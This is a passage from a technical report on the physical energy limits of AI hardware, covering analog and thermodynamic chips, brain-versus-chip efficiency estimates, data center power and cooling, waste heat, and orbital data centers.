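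Analog hardware can gain the most from large sums, because it can combine many products in one signal. A grid with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs performs 100 million multiplications but converts only 20,000 numbers between digital and analog form. If each conversion took a picojoule, conversion would add 0.0002 picojoules per multiplication. Saving energy is much harder with Whitelam's digit network, because the equivalent digital network performs only about 33 multiplications for each number loaded or read.

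### Which steps can avoid releasing heat

In *Thermodynamic bounds on energy use in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Alexei Tkachenko of Brookhaven National Laboratory derives thermodynamic limits on analog neural networks. Tkachenko distinguishes quasi-static machines, which never leave equilibrium, from machines that pass signals from layer to layer and reset after each use.

| Step | Least heat in principle |
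|---|---|
| Weighted sums in a passive medium, such as glass that scatters light | None |
| Resetting a neuron that is active half the time | 0.69 kT |
| Resetting a neuron that is active 1% of the time | 0.06 kT |
| Inference in a quasi-static network | None |
| Training N parameters on D examples in a quasi-static network | About 2NDkT |

A machine that resets its neurons must dissipate at least the Landauer bound for each neuron's on/off state. Tkachenko estimates this minimum at 10⁻¹⁴ joules per token for the language model Llama 65B, which uses about 4 joules per token on present chips. A machine that kept the input could in principle avoid even this minimum by using Bennett's method to uncompute the neurons' states.

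Tkachenko's quasi-static network never resets anything. Its energy is

H = Σ ½κᵢ (xᵢ − f(Σⱼ wⱼᵢxⱼ + bᵢ))²

Here xᵢ is a neuron's output, the wⱼᵢ are weights, bᵢ is a constant and f is the nonlinear function. Each term is zero when its neuron has exactly the value that the network's equations give it, so for any input the lowest energy is zero, at the correct output. The free energy is also the same for every input. Changing the input slowly enough therefore takes no net work, however large the network is. But this makes the computation slower, and a designer would still have to find a physical system with this energy function.

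Training, unlike inference, changes the weights. Thermal noise perturbs every weight, and variation between training examples adds more noise. Tkachenko requires the thermal noise to be no larger than the noise from the data, and finds that training then takes at least about 2kT of work per parameter per example. This is an estimate for one training method, not a limit on all learning, because another method might tolerate more noise or need fewer examples.

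For DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, the analog estimate is about 5 × 10⁻⁹ joules per training token, compared with 0.2 joules in practice. Tkachenko's formula for digital training at the Landauer bound gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ joules, about three times the analog estimate, though his table lists 5 × 10⁻⁸. The gap is small partly because a digital chip updates only the 37 billion parameters that the model uses for each token, while thermal noise in an analog machine affects all 671 billion. Digital weights are also much easier to copy after training.

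Cooling doesn't lower any of these minimums. Halving the operating temperature halves the heat, but even an ideal refrigerator then uses enough work to bring the total energy back to its original value.

### Extropic's random bits

Extropic's chips use a grid of random bits instead of continuous voltages. Extropic's *TSU 101 An Entirely New Type of Computing Hardware* (2025) describes the design as a sampling unit: the user supplies the parameters of a probability distribution, and the unit returns samples from it. Each node takes the value +1 or −1 at random. A weighted sum of its neighbors' values sets the odds:

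probability of +1 = 1/(1 + e^(−2(h + Σ Jⱼsⱼ)))

Here h is the node's own bias, sⱼ is a neighbor's value and Jⱼ is the strength of the connection. The nodes form a checkerboard pattern in which no two nodes of the same color are connected, so the chip can update half of them at a time. After enough updates, the grid's states follow the chosen distribution. Each node in the Z1 design connects to at most 16 nearby nodes, which keeps the wires short.

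The probability distribution of real images has many separate peaks, and a random process takes a very long time to move between them. Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025) therefore chain several grids together in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*. Each grid removes a little noise from the previous one's output, so no single grid has to represent all the variety in the images. They estimate that this system could generate small black-and-white pictures of clothing with about 10,000 times less energy than a graphics chip.

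The only hardware behind this estimate is a circuit that produces one random bit. Measurements showed that a control voltage sets the odds of each value as intended, and that the output stops depending on its previous value after about 100 nanoseconds. The group simulated the effects of manufacturing variation on the circuit and ran the image model on a graphics chip. They estimated that one node update uses about 2 femtojoules, based on simulated data for the random-bit circuit and physical models for the biasing circuit, clock and communication.

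Two femtojoules is about 480,000 kT, so the design operates far above the thermal limit. Its expected energy savings come from simple circuits and short wires. One picture takes about 20 nanojoules, using eight grids of 4,900 nodes with 250 updates per node. The comparison favors the graphics chip in one respect, because it uses the manufacturer's rated efficiency, which real programs rarely reach.

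Readout could cancel much of the saving. Amico and colleagues estimate that one readout of Z1 takes as much energy as 100 to 1,000 full updates of the chip. If a program had to pass its data through an ordinary processor after every 250 updates, readout would take between 0.4 and 4 times as much energy as sampling. Loading new inputs or couplings takes considerably more energy than readout, and the group recommends changing the couplings no more than about once a second. These constraints suit a chip that keeps sampling from one fixed model, but not one that has to respond to a stream of different questions.

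Z1's figures are also estimates, and the group ran all its example programs in software. In a separate experiment, Extropic used random bits from a test chip to sample a model with eight variables, while ordinary software did the rest. The results matched those from software-generated random numbers, which suggests that the chip's randomness is good, but the experiment didn't test the chip's energy use.

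For color photographs, Jelinčič and colleagues combined the simulated grids with a conventional neural network. The hybrid matched a purely conventional system whose network was about ten times larger. The smaller network still has to run on ordinary hardware, so the total energy saving is limited to about tenfold, however little energy the random bits use.

### The ten-million-fold claim

Diffusion models seem well suited to noisy hardware because each denoising step has the same mathematical form as the Langevin equation. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) adds that these models don't need every operation to be exactly repeatable, so a chip can use the natural randomness of silicon. Whitelam's *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025) explored the idea in digital simulations that turned noise into images.

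De (2026), in *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning*, claims that an analog system could use about 10⁷ times less energy than a graphics chip and describes the results as "production-scale". The results come from a computer calculation, not a physical device. De trained a network with 8.1 million parameters on small images of digits, took averaged signals from inside it, and calculated where an ideal set of analog elements would settle. The reported score of 0.99 measures how closely the settled values point in the same direction as the target signals, not the quality of any generated image.

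De's energy estimate is based on each of 128 elements using kT in each of 400 steps. De calculates a total of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, although the product is actually half that. Dividing the 8 millijoules assumed for a graphics chip by De's total gives 2 × 10¹³. De then allows a factor of 1,000 for converting signals between digital and analog form, which leaves about 10¹⁰, but gives no clear reason for the further drop to 10⁷.

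A small digital network also has to prepare the inputs for the analog elements. De puts its computation at 0.032% of the original model's. If it runs on the same kind of chip, the total energy saving can't exceed about 3,000-fold, even if the analog part uses no energy. Elsewhere the paper puts the digital share below 0.01%, which would raise the ceiling above 10,000-fold. A 10⁷-fold saving would require a digital share below 0.00001%.

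The comparison also involves different amounts of work, since 8 millijoules is the energy for one step of a full image model, while the analog elements solve 128 linear equations. Because the couplings are fixed, a digital chip could invert the coupling matrix once and then find each new solution with 16,384 multiplications and additions. At Rubin's FP16 efficiency, each solution would take about 15 nanojoules, half a million times less than the 8 millijoules De uses.

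## How close the human brain comes to the limits

The human brain also computes with noisy, partly analog signals, and its synapses (the connections between nerve cells) both store its weights and apply them. It runs on about 20 watts, around a hundredth of the power of one Rubin chip. Many people conclude from this that AI hardware could become far more efficient. Others think the brain is already close to the limit, which would leave little room for hardware to surpass the brain.

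### The energy budget

The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think* (2025). Its fuel is glucose, which cells use to make ATP. Less than half of the glucose's energy reaches the ATP, so *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) puts the brain's usable power at 9.6 watts. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, gets 4.4 watts of that.

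A neuron, or nerve cell, signals by firing a spike, a voltage pulse that travels along its output fiber (the axon) to thousands of synapses. There the spike can release chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) uses estimates in which synaptic transmission takes about 44% of the cortex's energy, spikes take 16%, and the other 40% keeps the cells alive and maintains their resting voltage.

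At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the Landauer bound is 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If all the brain's heat came from erasing random bits at this minimum, it could erase

20/(3.0 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

*Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* estimates that the cortex alone performs 1.2 × 10²¹ operations per second, assuming it works at the Landauer limit. That assumption is very hard to defend. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), the physicist points out that most of the entropy the brain produces comes from cell maintenance and other processes unrelated to computation. The brain's signals also use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires.

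### The energy of a neural signal

In 1998, Simon Laughlin and colleagues measured the energy that cells in a blowfly's eye use to pass on information. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the result as roughly 10⁵ to 10⁸ kT per bit. Chemical synapses are at the low end of this range.

Figures for the human brain are similar. A typical synapse in the cortex uses about 7,000 glucose molecules per second, according to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* (2014). At 32 ATP molecules per glucose molecule, that supplies about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per second. Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) cites a separate estimate of 10⁻¹⁴ joules for each spike that a synapse transmits, which is 3.4 million times the Landauer bound, and 10⁻¹⁰ joules for firing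 the spike, which is 34 billion times the bound.

As in AI chips, much of this energy goes into communication. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, separated the energy a neuron uses to combine its inputs from the energy it uses to send the result. They attributed 0.2 watts to computation and over 20 times as much to long-distance communication. In their 2021 version, the ratio was about 35. The change shows how much such estimates depend on their assumptions, but communication dominates in both versions. Even computation alone used about 10⁸ times the theoretical minimum energy per bit.

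### Estimating the brain's operations per second

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He compared four ways of estimating this:

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP per second |
|---|---|
| Simulating neurons and synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Scaling up from the retina or visual cortex | 10¹² to 10²⁰ |
| Energy budget and the Landauer bound | at most 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |
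| Comparing communication with that of computers | 10¹⁴ or less, up to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The simulation estimate starts from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving a spike every one to ten seconds. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second. A simple model needs one FLOP for each event, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 to cover learning and other complications. Computing when each of 10¹¹ neurons fires takes another 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, depending on the model.

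The second row compares part of the brain with a program that does a similar job. An image classifier that processes ten pictures a second needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. Scaling this up requires guessing what share of the visual cortex does the same work, and how much larger the program would have to be to see as well as a person. Carlsmith calls his numbers for these "very made-up".

The energy-based estimate divides the brain's 7 × 10²¹ possible erasures per second by the number of bits that one FLOP erases. The result is about 10²¹ FLOP per second if an 8-bit operation erases only 8 bits, and about 10¹⁹ if it erases about 500, as in an ordinary digital multiplier. Neither figure is a strict upper limit, because reversible computing needs very few erasures. Carlsmith finds the high energy use of the brain's known mechanisms more persuasive than this bound. The brain uses at most about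 2 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules per second, about 35 times fewer than the number of possible erasures.

The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much biological detail matters. Updating every synapse each millisecond, instead of only when a spike arrives, raises the simulation estimate to at least 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. But simulating too much detail can greatly inflate the estimate. Carlsmith illustrates this by estimating the computing power of Nvidia's V100, an older AI chip, as if nobody knew how it worked. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per clock cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, 200,000 times what the chip can do.

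He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. At Rubin's efficiency for dense FP4 arithmetic, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second takes about 53 watts, and the simulation range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ takes between half a watt and 5 kilowatts. In 2015, the physicist Lawrence Krauss estimated that a computer with the capabilities of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts.

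Memory is a separate requirement. If each synapse stores 5 bits, the brain holds 60 to 600 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 200 to 2,000 Rubin chips.

The brain's distance from the Landauer bound is just as uncertain, because it depends on what counts as an operation:

| One operation | Number per second | Joules each, at 20 watts | Multiples of the Landauer bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron fires | 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
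| A spike reaches a synapse | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹² to 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7 × 10⁸ to 7 × 10⁶ |
| One FLOP in a very detailed neuron model | 10²¹ | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 7 |

Sandberg uses the count in the top row because a simple mathematical model of neurons loses about one bit of information per spike. This puts the brain 11 orders of magnitude from the limit. The bottom row would put it almost at the limit, but only if the brain needed every step of the simulation.

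### Cannell and Yudkowsky

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain uses at most about ten times the minimum energy possible for its size. He later used this argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI who, by Cannell's account, had put the figure at about a million times the thermodynamic minimum. If Yudkowsky is right, hardware could keep improving long after it matches the brain. Cannell thinks there is much less room for improvement, and therefore expects AI to advance more gradually.

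*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes Cannell's physics, starting with the energy of a reliable signal. Cannell allows about 1 electronvolt (39 kT at 300 kelvin) for a reliable bit, over 50 times the Landauer bound. The paper argues that a bit can have a high energy barrier without dissipating that energy as heat, as the feedback-trap control experiment showed. Cannell answers that conventional chips and brains do dissipate it. That may be true, but the figure would then be a limit only on that class of device. It also accounts for less than two of the six orders of magnitude.

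They also disagree about wires. Cannell treats a wire as a row of segments about a nanometer long, each of which dissipates the energy of one bit. This gives about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimeter. The brain has roughly a million kilometers of wiring, which would use about 1 watt if each wire carried an average of 10 bits per second.

The model's prediction is close to the energy of real chip wires at 1 volt, which Cannell considers strong evidence for the model. But the energy of a real wire depends on its shape and insulation, which don't appear in the Landauer bound. A reader's comment on *Brain Efficiency* gives the counterexample of an Ethernet cable, which can carry 10 gigabits per second in each direction over 100 meters, with 2 to 5 watts used at each end. That is 2 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, at least 20 times less than Cannell's figure for reliable wires. Landauer's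 chain of memory cells has no minimum energy.

Cannell and the critique differ most on what a synapse does. Cannell treats each synaptic event as an analog multiplication with up to 8 bits of precision, which requires tens of thousands of charged particles and about 6,000 electronvolts (10⁻¹⁵ joules) to overcome noise. The critique counts only the 16 input bits as erased, so it puts the minimum energy for a digital 8-bit multiplication at less than 0.32 electronvolts.

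Both figures are questionable. At 1 electronvolt per gate, Wee and colleagues' 391-gate multiplier would use about 400 electronvolts, not counting wires. That is over a thousand times the critique's figure but only a fifteenth of Cannell's. Cannell also cites measurements that put the average precision of synapses at around 5 bits, which would lower his minimum 64-fold, to about 94 electronvolts. A real synapse uses over 600 times that minimum.

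Both headline claims are therefore compatible with the same measurement. Transmitting a spike across a synapse takes about 10⁻¹⁴ joules, which is ten times Cannell's minimum for an 8-bit analog multiplication and 6.5 orders of magnitude above the Landauer bound. Cannell's claim is wrong as a claim about thermodynamics. He has accepted that he should say "limits for conventional computation", and with that qualification the claim is plausible, though it depends heavily on the 8-bit assumption.

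### Energy for the same task

Comparing the energy that a person and a computer use on the same task avoids the need to define an operation, but the answer depends on the task. Sandberg gives the example of sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. The person's brain uses 72,000 joules in that hour. A 100-watt processor that took as long as 100 microseconds would use 0.01 joules, about seven million times less.

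Writing is a fairer test for comparing the brain with a language model. If a person takes half an hour to write 500 words, the brain uses 36,000 joules and the whole body about five times as much. The same text is about 670 tokens. Llama 65B, an older model, uses about 4 joules per token, or about 2,700 joules in total.

For a larger model that uses 400 billion weights per token, Rubin's specifications imply about 0.04 joules per token when many users share the chip at full speed, and 16 joules when it serves one user:

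| Writing 500 words | Joules |
|---|---|
| Human brain, half an hour | 36,000 |
| Model on a fully shared chip | 28 |
| Model on a chip with one user | 11,000 |
| Fully shared chip, with 20,000 tokens of reasoning first | 900 |
| Chip with one user, with 20,000 tokens of reasoning first | 340,000 |

Servers, networking and cooling would roughly double the model's figures. The model could need hundreds of times less energy than the brain or many times more, depending on how people use the chip. The table also assumes that the two texts are equally good.

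*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) argues that efficiency comparisons are meaningful only when both systems are tested on the same benchmark and the same rules determine which energy counts. Those rules make a large difference when training is included. A brain running at 20 watts for 20 years uses 1.3 × 10¹⁰ joules. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 4 × 10¹⁴ joules at the H100's rated FP16 efficiency, almost 30,000 times as much. But many people can use one model, while each person has to train a separate brain. Divided among 100 million users, the model's training energy is about 4 million joules per person, thousands of times less than a brain's.

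A machine can also be much less efficient than the brain and still be cheap to run. In the discussion of *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates that graphics chips could run many copies of a brain-sized network at about a kilowatt per copy, roughly 100 times the brain's usable power. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one copy would cost about $700 a year. Another participant makes a comparison with flight, where a plane with plenty of cheap fuel is faster than a bird that flies efficiently on the calories it can find.

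## Supplying energy and removing heat

Chip inefficiency matters less if a data center can get more power and remove the extra heat. Nearly all the energy that enters a chip leaves as heat, so the need for cooling grows with power use.

### How much power AI uses

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts to run at full power, close to New York State's peak demand. The estimate multiplies each chip's rated power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other overhead. Actual consumption is lower because chips don't always run at full power. Gartner (2026) forecasts that data centers will use 565 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that the forecast attributes 31% of this to AI servers. That share is equivalent to an average of about 20 gigawatts, not counting the servers' cooling.

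The power that AI data centers need has roughly doubled every year, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). That would put capacity near 60 gigawatts by the end of 2026. World electricity use averages about 3,200 gigawatts, so at this rate AI's capacity would match it before the end of 2032. Forecasts assume slower growth. Gartner expects the power needed by all data centers together to grow 22% a year, from 132 gigawatts in 2026 to 290 by 2030.

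The main constraints on supply today are paperwork and equipment. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes developers turning to on-site gas plants because grid connections are slow, and reports conditional deals for 45 gigawatts of small nuclear reactors. In TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*, Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data center energy, says the US has enough power and blames permits and grid studies for the delays. Ostrovsky adds that xAI got a 140-megawatt site running in 122 days with gas turbines. If data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% by using less power at peak times, the US grid could supply another 76 gigawatts.

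Individual sites are growing even faster. The record capacity of a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest planned site it tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 gigawatts for computing hardware in 2028 (Epoch AI, 2026). The largest US power plant can generate around 7 gigawatts, about three times as much.

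### From the chip to the open air

Nvidia's Rubin draws up to 2,300 watts, and its processor has roughly 16 square centimeters of silicon. If all the heat came from that silicon, the heat flux would be about 140 watts per square centimeter, nearly 20 times that of a kitchen hotplate. The memory beside the processor produces up to half the heat, so the processor's actual flux is probably between 70 and 140 watts per square centimeter.

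Air can't easily carry this much heat away. If the coolant warms by 10 kelvin, removing 2,300 watts takes 3.3 liters of water a minute, or more than 11,000 liters of air. Ostrovsky explains that in modern data centers, metal plates absorb the heat, and liquid flowing through them carries it to a separate stream of water, which releases it outdoors.

Cooling limits how densely engineers can pack computation:

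operations per second per cm² = heat flux/energy per operation

At 140 watts per square centimeter and 51 femtojoules per FP4 operation, a processor can perform at most 2.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per square centimeter. Stacking ten such processors would shorten the wires between them but send ten times as much heat through the same surface. The stack would need coolant channels between its layers, or processors that use much less energy per operation.

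### Warming the planet

Heat released outdoors eventually has to leave the Earth as infrared radiation. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that an ideal surface at absolute temperature T radiates per square meter:

power = σT⁴

where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin⁴. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square meter, averaged over its whole surface, and radiates the same amount. An ideal surface would do this at 255 kelvin. (The ground is warmer because greenhouse gases trap heat.)

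Suppose waste heat adds 1% to the absorbed sunlight. The Earth must then radiate 1% more, and because radiation grows as the fourth power of temperature, the temperature has to rise by only a quarter of 1%:

¼ × 0.01 × 255 K ≈ 0.6 K

This is the warming before feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat, so the final warming would probably be two or three times as large.

One percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, about 60 times all the power people use today and 40,000 times AI's power capacity at the end of 2025. AI would reach that level after about 15 more doublings, so planetary heating won't limit AI soon, but it would eventually limit growth powered by nuclear fusion. Fusion adds heat by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, and power beamed from space adds heat by bringing in sunlight that would have missed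 the Earth. A solar panel on the ground mostly uses sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, so it adds heat only if it is darker than the surface it covers.

The table assumes panels that reflect 10% of sunlight and convert 25% of it to electricity:

| Source of one joule of electricity | Heat added to the Earth |
|---|---|
| Fusion plant that is 40% efficient | 2.5 J |
| Power from space, with an 85% efficient receiver | 1.2 J |
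| Panels on pale desert that reflects 35% of sunlight | 1.0 J |
| Panels on grassland that reflects 20% | 0.4 J |
| Panels on dark ground that reflects 10% | 0 J |

Ground-based solar power adds much less heat than the alternatives in most places, but it loses most of that advantage in a bright desert.

### Why refrigeration doesn't beat the Landauer bound

The Landauer bound is proportional to temperature, so erasing a bit at 4.2 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, can release 71 times less heat than at 300 kelvin. But a refrigerator then has to move that heat from the cold chip to the warm room. Suppose it takes heat Q from the chip, uses work W and releases Q + W into the room. The second law requires the room to gain at least as much entropy as the chip loses:

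(Q + W)/T(room) ≥ Q/T(chip)

The total energy Q + W is therefore at least Q × T(room)/T(chip). For one random bit, Q is at least kT(chip) ln 2, so the chip's temperature cancels:

Q + W ≥ kT(room) ln 2

At 4.2 kelvin, even an ideal refrigerator uses 70 joules of work for every joule of heat it removes, and real ones use several times more. In simulations by Fridman and colleagues, the superconducting vortex memory used about five times the Landauer bound at 4.2 kelvin to erase a bit. With an ideal refrigerator, the total energy, including cooling, would be five times the room-temperature bound. With a refrigerator that uses 300 joules per joule removed, the total would be about 21 times the room-temperature bound, or 6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, which is less than a thousandth of what an ordinary chip uses to switch a gate.

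Cooling can save energy overall if a device's energy use falls faster than its temperature. In an ideal CMOS chip, the supply voltage could fall in proportion to temperature without increasing the share of energy lost to leakage, so the switching energy, CV², would fall as the temperature squared. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the switching energy would be one-fifteenth of its value at 300 kelvin. Including the energy used by an ideal refrigerator would multiply this by 3.9, leaving an almost fourfold saving. A refrigerator that used 10 joules per joule of heat removed would reduce the saving to a factor of 1.4. Real transistors also improve less with cooling than this ideal chip, so the saving could disappear.

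A naturally cold place helps because it needs no refrigerator. Releasing heat into a lake at 275 kelvin instead of a room at 300 lowers the bound by 8%. Deep space, at 2.7 kelvin, could in principle lower it 110-fold. But a cold radiator emits very little heat. The number of random bits that a machine can erase per second for each square meter of radiator is at most

σT⁴/(kT ln 2)

which grows as T³. Cooling a radiator from 330 to 33 kelvin cuts the least energy per erasure tenfold, but cuts the maximum rate of erasure a thousandfold. This suits a machine that is short of energy and has plenty of space and time.

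In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that a civilization could think forever on a finite store of energy by sleeping for longer and longer periods while the universe cooled, and using a fixed fraction of its remaining energy each time it woke. The plan fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, because the temperature would then level off at about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. At that temperature, each joule could erase at most about 5 × 10⁵² random bits, though reversible computing would avoid this particular limit.

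### Data centers in orbit

A satellite in a suitable orbit gets almost continuous sunlight, but it can lose heat only by radiating it, because a vacuum carries no heat away by contact. This makes cooling harder than Smith (2026) suggests in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, which says orbital data centers need no cooling water because space is so cold.

An ideal surface at 330 kelvin (57 °C) radiates about 670 watts per square meter from each side. A data center that used 1 gigawatt would therefore need

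10⁹/(2 × 670) ≈ 750,000 m²

or 0.75 square kilometers of two-sided radiator. Real surfaces emit about 10% less and also absorb infrared from the Earth, which raises the area to about 0.9 square kilometers, even if the radiator stays edge-on to the Sun. Hotter radiators can be smaller. At 350 kelvin, the ideal area falls by a fifth. The solar panels would need more space than the radiators, about 3 square kilometers at 25% efficiency.

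The hardware in orbit so far is tiny by comparison. In November 2025, the US company Starcloud launched a satellite the size of a small fridge (O'Callaghan, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space*). It carried one Nvidia H100. Starcloud has since raised $250 million, but it may struggle to book launches after SpaceX retires its Falcon 9 rocket in 2028 (Dina, 2026, *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*).

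Google launched the first test satellite for its Project Suncatcher on October 1, 2026, and plans a year of experiments with it, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Google is taking the data center race off-planet*. It has run a small language model, Gemma 4, on one of its four AI chips. According to TechRadar, the satellite generates about 1 kilowatt, enough to run one chip at a time for about 20 minutes.

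These tests can show whether chips survive launch and radiation, but they show little about cooling at scale. Radiating one kilowatt takes only 0.75 square meters of ideal two-sided radiator, and a fridge-sized satellite already has more surface than that.

SpaceX's plans are much larger. On November 25, 2026, the FCC, which regulates radio frequencies in the US, approved the company's request for one million data center satellites, called Starmind. Smith reports that SpaceX must deploy 10% of them by November 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. If it only just met the first deadline, it would have to deploy an average of 365 satellites a day to meet the second. The American Astronomical Society objected that the satellites would damage astronomy, and others warned of collisions and of pollution from satellites burning up in the atmosphere. The FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and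 the environment were outside its jurisdiction.

SpaceX's first design for an orbital data center satellite, AI1, has 120 kilowatts for computing and 150 at peak, according to *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft* (James, 2026). Each satellite would need roughly 90 to 110 square meters of ideal radiator to remove its heat. A million of them would supply 120 gigawatts for computing, four times AI's total power capacity at the end of 2025.

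Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, the computer for the Starmind satellites, on December 1, 2026, with a launch planned for 2027. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) describes a liquid loop that carries heat from 72 Rubin chips to fold-out radiators, and notes that a satellite with enough electricity may still have to slow its computing if it can't shed its heat. Power could be a problem too. At Rubin's lower standard setting of 1,800 watts per chip, the 72 chips alone would draw 130 kilowatts, so a satellite with AI1's 120 kilowatts couldn't run them all continuously at that setting.

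Elon Musk has predicted that by around the end of 2028, SpaceX will deploy more computing power in orbit each month than the world does on the ground. If data centers on the ground keep adding 30 gigawatts a year, SpaceX would have to launch more than 10,000 satellites of AI1's size every month to match them, which seems very unlikely by the end of 2028.

Cost is the main objection to data centers in space. According to TechRadar, Corio said they could cost up to 100 times as much as those on the ground. Travis Beals, who leads Suncatcher, doesn't expect orbital computing to become cheaper within five years, and SpaceX warned in the filing for its stock market listing that it might never be commercially viable. Free sunlight doesn't save much, because an AI chip costs far more than the electricity it uses. Orbit makes economic sense only if launches become very cheap or if permits and power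 become much harder to get on the ground.

### Fourteen orders of magnitude

Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth, and by about nine more with the Sun's entire output. They consider only how much energy the chips could use, not regulation or other human constraints.

Their 300,000-fold estimate for Earth multiplies two factors. AI's share of electricity could rise 100-fold, from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30%, and solar power could increase the economy's energy capture 3,000-fold. The first factor is out of date. Data centers use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). If AI servers use 31% of that, AI's share is about 0.5% and could grow only 20- to 60-fold. Using a middle value of 35 lowers the total to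 about 100,000-fold.

The 3,000-fold increase in solar power is less plausible. It would supply 3,000 times today's electricity use, or 10¹⁶ watts. The world's land receives an average of about 2.7 × 10¹⁶ watts of sunlight, so panels would have to cover all of it, including Antarctica, and convert over a third of the light. Covering land that reflects about a quarter of sunlight with panels that reflect a tenth would also warm the planet by up to 2 kelvin before feedbacks. Panels with 25% efficiency on 5% of the land would produce about 100 times today's electricity. Combined with the 35-fold rise in AI's share, that would allow AI's power use to grow by about 3.5 orders of magnitude. Five orders of magnitude is a reasonable physical ceiling for Earth, but growth is unlikely to reach it while people want land for other uses.

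The figure of nine orders of magnitude for space is arithmetically correct, since the Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about two billion times what reaches the Earth. Waste heat wouldn't rule out using this power. A complete shell around the Sun could lose heat only from its outer side, but at 1.4 times the Earth's distance from the Sun it would settle at about 330 kelvin. Finding enough material would be harder, because at one kilogram per square meter the shell would need about 1.7 times the mass of Mercury.

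SpaceX describes its satellites as a "first step" toward a civilization that can harness the Sun's full power (quoted in FCC, 2026). The full set of one million satellites, at 120 kilowatts each, would use less than one part in 10¹⁵ of that power.
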